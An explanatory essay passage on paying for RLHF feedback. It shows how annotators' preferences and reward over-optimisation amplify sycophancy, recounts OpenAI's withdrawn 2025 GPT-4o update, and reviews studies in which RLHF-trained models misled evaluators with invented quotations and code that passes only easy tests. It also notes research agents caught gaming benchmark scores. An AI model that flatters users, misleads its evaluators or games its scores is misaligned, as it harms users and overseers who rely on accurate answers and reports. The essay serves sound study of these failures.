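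Revenue also rises for reasons unrelated to results. Mercor's run rate grew nearly sevenfold between September 2025 and November 2026. Its revenue would have grown as much whether the extra work made models more honest, made them better at Excel or was never used in a final model. If a vendor replaced $30-an-hour annotators with $110-an-hour experts whose labels were no better, its revenue for the same hours would more than triple, and the alignment gain per dollar would fall by almost three quarters.

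## When paid judges reward the wrong behaviour

An honest and careful annotator can still reward a bad answer, because she can only judge what she can see in it. Suppose a user writes, "Turmeric is natural, so it won't affect my warfarin, right?" One answer agrees and compliments the user on reading up. The other says that turmeric may increase the risk of bleeding. An annotator who has never heard of the interaction reads both closely and picks the first. She would pick it again a week later, and most of her colleagues would too, so the usual checks for carelessness would miss the mistake.

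Annotators reward sycophancy when they choose an answer that tells them what they want to hear over a more accurate one. They can also reward an answer that only seems well supported, such as one that cites an invented study. Training on these choices can make both kinds of answer far more common than they were among the answers the annotators judged.

### From one comparison to a trained model

One wrong choice barely changes a reward model. But if annotators make 1,000 comparisons like this one and choose the agreeing answer 600 times, the best-fitting reward model under the Bradley-Terry formula scores agreeing answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

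RLHF then makes high-scoring answers more likely, subject to a penalty, with weight w, for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(score / w), then rescales the chances so they add up to 1. If the starting model agreed with the user's false claim 20% of the time, the odds of agreement were 1 to 4. A weight of 1 multiplies those odds by 1.5, and a weight of 0.1 multiplies them by about 58.

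The second column of the table shows the result. The third shows a case where the annotators did better. There, every correction scores 1 and almost every agreeing answer scores 0, but one agreeing answer in 100 cites a convincing but invented study and scores 3.

| Weight on the penalty | Agreement always scores 0.41 higher | Only a few agreeing answers score high |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
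| 1 | 27% | 10% |
| 1/3 | 46% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 94% | Over 99% |

In the second column, training on a 60–40 preference among annotators produces a model that agrees with the false claim 94% of the time. In the third, gentle training halves the rate of agreement, but stronger training on the same scores makes the model agree almost always. This is reward over-optimisation, where raising the score past some point makes the answers worse by the standard the score was supposed to represent.

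*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves both effects in general form. Under gentle training, agreement with false claims rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong training, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, so agreement can rise even if corrections score higher on average. The same holds when a developer skips training and instead has the model write many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the paper's experiments, reward gaps between agreement and correction were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested.

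Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Training the smaller models on more data delayed the fall, which supports buying more labels. But the experiment treated the large model's labels as correct by definition, so it couldn't test what happens when answers fool the judge.

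Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that would stop sycophancy from rising. It is a penalty on answers that agree with false claims. In the second column, subtracting 0.41 from the reward for those answers would be enough. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which of its users' claims are false, and for claims about drug interactions it would probably have to pay someone who knows.

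*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in an annotator's state can also bias her choices, that the reward model can learn this bias, and that training can amplify it in the same way.

### How far annotators favour agreement

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five tended to change their answers to suit the user. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

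"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether annotators had encouraged models to agree with users, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The annotators also favoured truthful answers.

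A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Five crowd workers without internet access then judged each pair, and they generally chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one a reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

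Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, two kinds of sycophancy fell. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this training, so human comparisons can't have been the only cause.

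Newer work from Meta suggests that annotators favour agreement less than many people assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, note that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had a language model rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. They applied this method to human choices from HH-RLHF, votes by visitors to Arena, and the multi-country Community Alignment data.

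| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of the gap came from cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more likely to be the more agreeable one by 23.4 points in Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but less likely by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

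A small gap can still matter after strong training. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, close to the 60% in the example above. A reward model that learns "agreement scores higher" from users who were right may apply the same rule to users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest that developers check how preferences divide between valid and invalid claims before training, and rebalance the data where annotators rewarded agreement with invalid claims.

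*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can easily learn to reward agreement in place of the real reason. The paper doesn't measure this, and the Community Alignment result counts against the strongest form of the claim, since those annotators gave agreement almost no advantage. The argument does support paying for rubrics and written criticism, which record the reason as well as the verdict.

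Better comparisons would not remove other causes of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than versions trained with rubrics that played down those values. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A developer that sees sycophancy in its product should test for these causes before blaming its annotators.

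### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

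This can happen even when the main signal has no fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. The two answers tie at 25%. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

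Before release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used in the release decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. These testers were OpenAI's own staff, not annotators from a vendor.

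OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive metrics. It released the update because users liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

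OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing.

#### Free ratings and paid review

The testers who sensed a problem were paid to look for one, while ChatGPT's users were rating answers to their own questions, often moments after reading them. A user who believes turmeric is safe may give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees, and she has no reason to check it first. A paid annotator has no stake in being told she is right, and the developer can give her instructions, sources and time, and check her work.

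Free ratings have the advantage of covering what people really ask, in quantities no developer could afford to buy. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This suggests that developers could use the ratings to find bad answers for paid reviewers to examine, but should be much more cautious about training a model to get thumbs-ups.

The Meta study offers some support for the distinction. As the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high, the more agreeable answer's advantage grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena's unpaid voters but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among HH-RLHF's paid crowd workers. On low-stakes claims, however, the paid workers favoured agreement more than the voters did. The two groups also judged different answers to different questions, so payment may not explain the difference.

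### Answers that mislead the evaluator

Paid evaluators can also be wrong about matters of fact, and training may exploit this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people on two tasks with known answers. In the first, 35 evaluators recruited through Upwork read a question about a story and a model's argument for one of two answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

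On the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them good reason to try. Each saw answers from the model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Arena. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written simple tests.

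| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | All decisions that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. After training, the reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests evaluators tried. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the students evaluating the code spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

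The three-minute limit made the reading task very hard. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,750 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would have time for only a fifth of an average story.

#### A challenge to the experiment

The study's numbers are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code and found that the reward models were never given the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward plausibility but not accuracy. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story. In 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could learn little except how to argue.

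Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they hid the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, as the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

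They did not hire people to judge the new answers, and they reran only one of the three setups. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on annotators' judgments.

A reward model that has never seen the story, like an annotator who compares answers about turmeric without looking anything up, lacks the facts needed to judge an answer. Across the two studies, training produced persuasion when neither the judge nor the reward model had the facts, and accuracy when both did. Before paying for more comparisons, a developer should therefore check that its annotators and its reward model can both see the evidence needed to judge answers correctly.

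### Helping the judge

#### More time and sources

The simplest way to help annotators is to let them look things up. In the Skywork experiments described earlier, annotators who checked facts and ran code improved a reward model much more than those who judged unaided. That 2025 result doesn't show how much more often the annotators chose correctly. Sources can also mislead annotators. Someone who searches for turmeric may find a shop's website saying it is safe with everything, so the instructions should specify which sources to trust.

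#### Critiques written by a model

A developer can have a model list the faults in an answer, then ask the annotator to check each one before judging. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had such critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by paid people 63% of the time.

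CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting bad criticism. False alarms can cancel the benefit of critiques. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Unaided annotators miss 100 of them and wrongly reject 40 good answers, for 140 errors. With critiques, they miss only 40 and still wrongly reject the same 40 good answers, but the critic reports nonexistent faults in another 80. If annotators believe half of these false reports, they make 120 errors. If they believe all of them, they make 160, more than they made without help.

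Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies, apart from Saunders's work, had tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may do much worse on answers that training has made convincing.

#### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person who can't easily check the facts decides between them. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's false claims. Michael and colleagues tried this in 2023 with human debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

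Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who hadn't read the story were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The judges could also see which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen's reward model had none of these aids.

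Debate still left people wrong 12% of the time, presumably when the wrong side was more convincing. It may also help less when the judge can see every source the debaters have. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that, when weaker models were the judges, debate clearly beat answering without help on reading tasks like these but gave mixed results on subjects such as mathematics. For the turmeric question, a debater who can quote a verified case report should help an annotator much more than one who can only argue.

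#### Assisted non-experts, with experts to check

A developer can also use a method called sandwiching to test whether the help it gives annotators works. Non-experts work with a model to answer questions that they couldn't answer well alone. Experts, who take no part until the end, then check how many of the answers are right. If the non-experts come close to the experts' accuracy, the developer can use them on questions that the experts never see.

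Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple version in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering exam questions and timed reading questions. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant alone, which means they rejected some of its mistakes.

These experiments on critiques, debate and assisted judging used models from 2022 to 2024. Current models are better at both helping and misleading judges, so a developer should measure the effect again with its own model before relying on these figures.

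### Automated researchers and human researchers

If a trustworthy test for a failure already exists, a developer may not need people to judge each answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour at a time, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

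For comparison, Anthropic paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see their scores and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score while the human proposals closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

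Sycophancy was harder to fix than deception. In two of the sycophancy tests, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. A monitor also detected cheating in 2.4% of all attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same model hoping for a lucky score.

The result most relevant to buying feedback comes from an experiment on a large model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 examples, built from templates and public data, that closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. By contrast, Llama 2's developers used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

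This doesn't show that 2,400 free examples can replace bought feedback. The early version had already had some alignment training, the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through further training. People also had to choose the benchmarks and check that they measured the right thing. A benchmark that rewarded flattery would have led the agents to the same mistake as a flattered annotator, and more quickly. For failures that are already easy to measure, though, a developer could reasonably spend less on routine labels and more on people who write and check hidden tests.

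### More labels, better judges or more help

To decide among these, a developer needs to know how often its annotators are right on each kind of question. It can pay an expert to judge 200 comparisons that ordinary annotators have already judged, which costs $10,000 at $50 each. The annotators' true accuracy is probably within 7 percentage points of the rate at which they agree with the expert.

If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time, so more labels help. But if each is right only 45% of the time because most believe the same false claim, for example about turmeric, the majority is right 41% of the time, and more labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong answer.

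The table compares ways to judge questions of that second kind. The prices follow earlier examples, and the accuracy figures for assisted annotators and pharmacists are invented.

| Who judges each comparison | Cost | Chance of a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided annotator | $5 | 45% |
| Majority of five unaided annotators | $25 | 41% |
| One annotator with double the time, good sources and a critique | $10 | 80% |
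| Majority of three such annotators | $30 | 90% |
| One pharmacist | $50 | 95% |

Helping one annotator costs $5 more per comparison than leaving her unaided and prevents 35 errors per 100 comparisons, which works out to about $14 per error prevented. Adding two more assisted annotators costs about $210 per further error prevented, and replacing all three with a pharmacist costs about $370. A developer that thinks a wrong label does $100 of damage should therefore pay for one assisted annotator, and one that thinks it does $500 should pay for a pharmacist. The order of these options would change if help raised accuracy only to 55%, so the developer should first give the help to a random half of the annotators and have an expert count the errors it prevents and causes.

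The table applies only to questions of fact. On questions of value, the money should go to a larger and more representative group of people.

High accuracy on ordinary answers can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated only one agreeing answer in 100, so a random sample of 200 comparisons might include one such answer or none. After each round of training, the developer should have an expert read the 100 answers that the reward model scored highest, because further training will make those answers more common. This review costs $5,000 at the same price.
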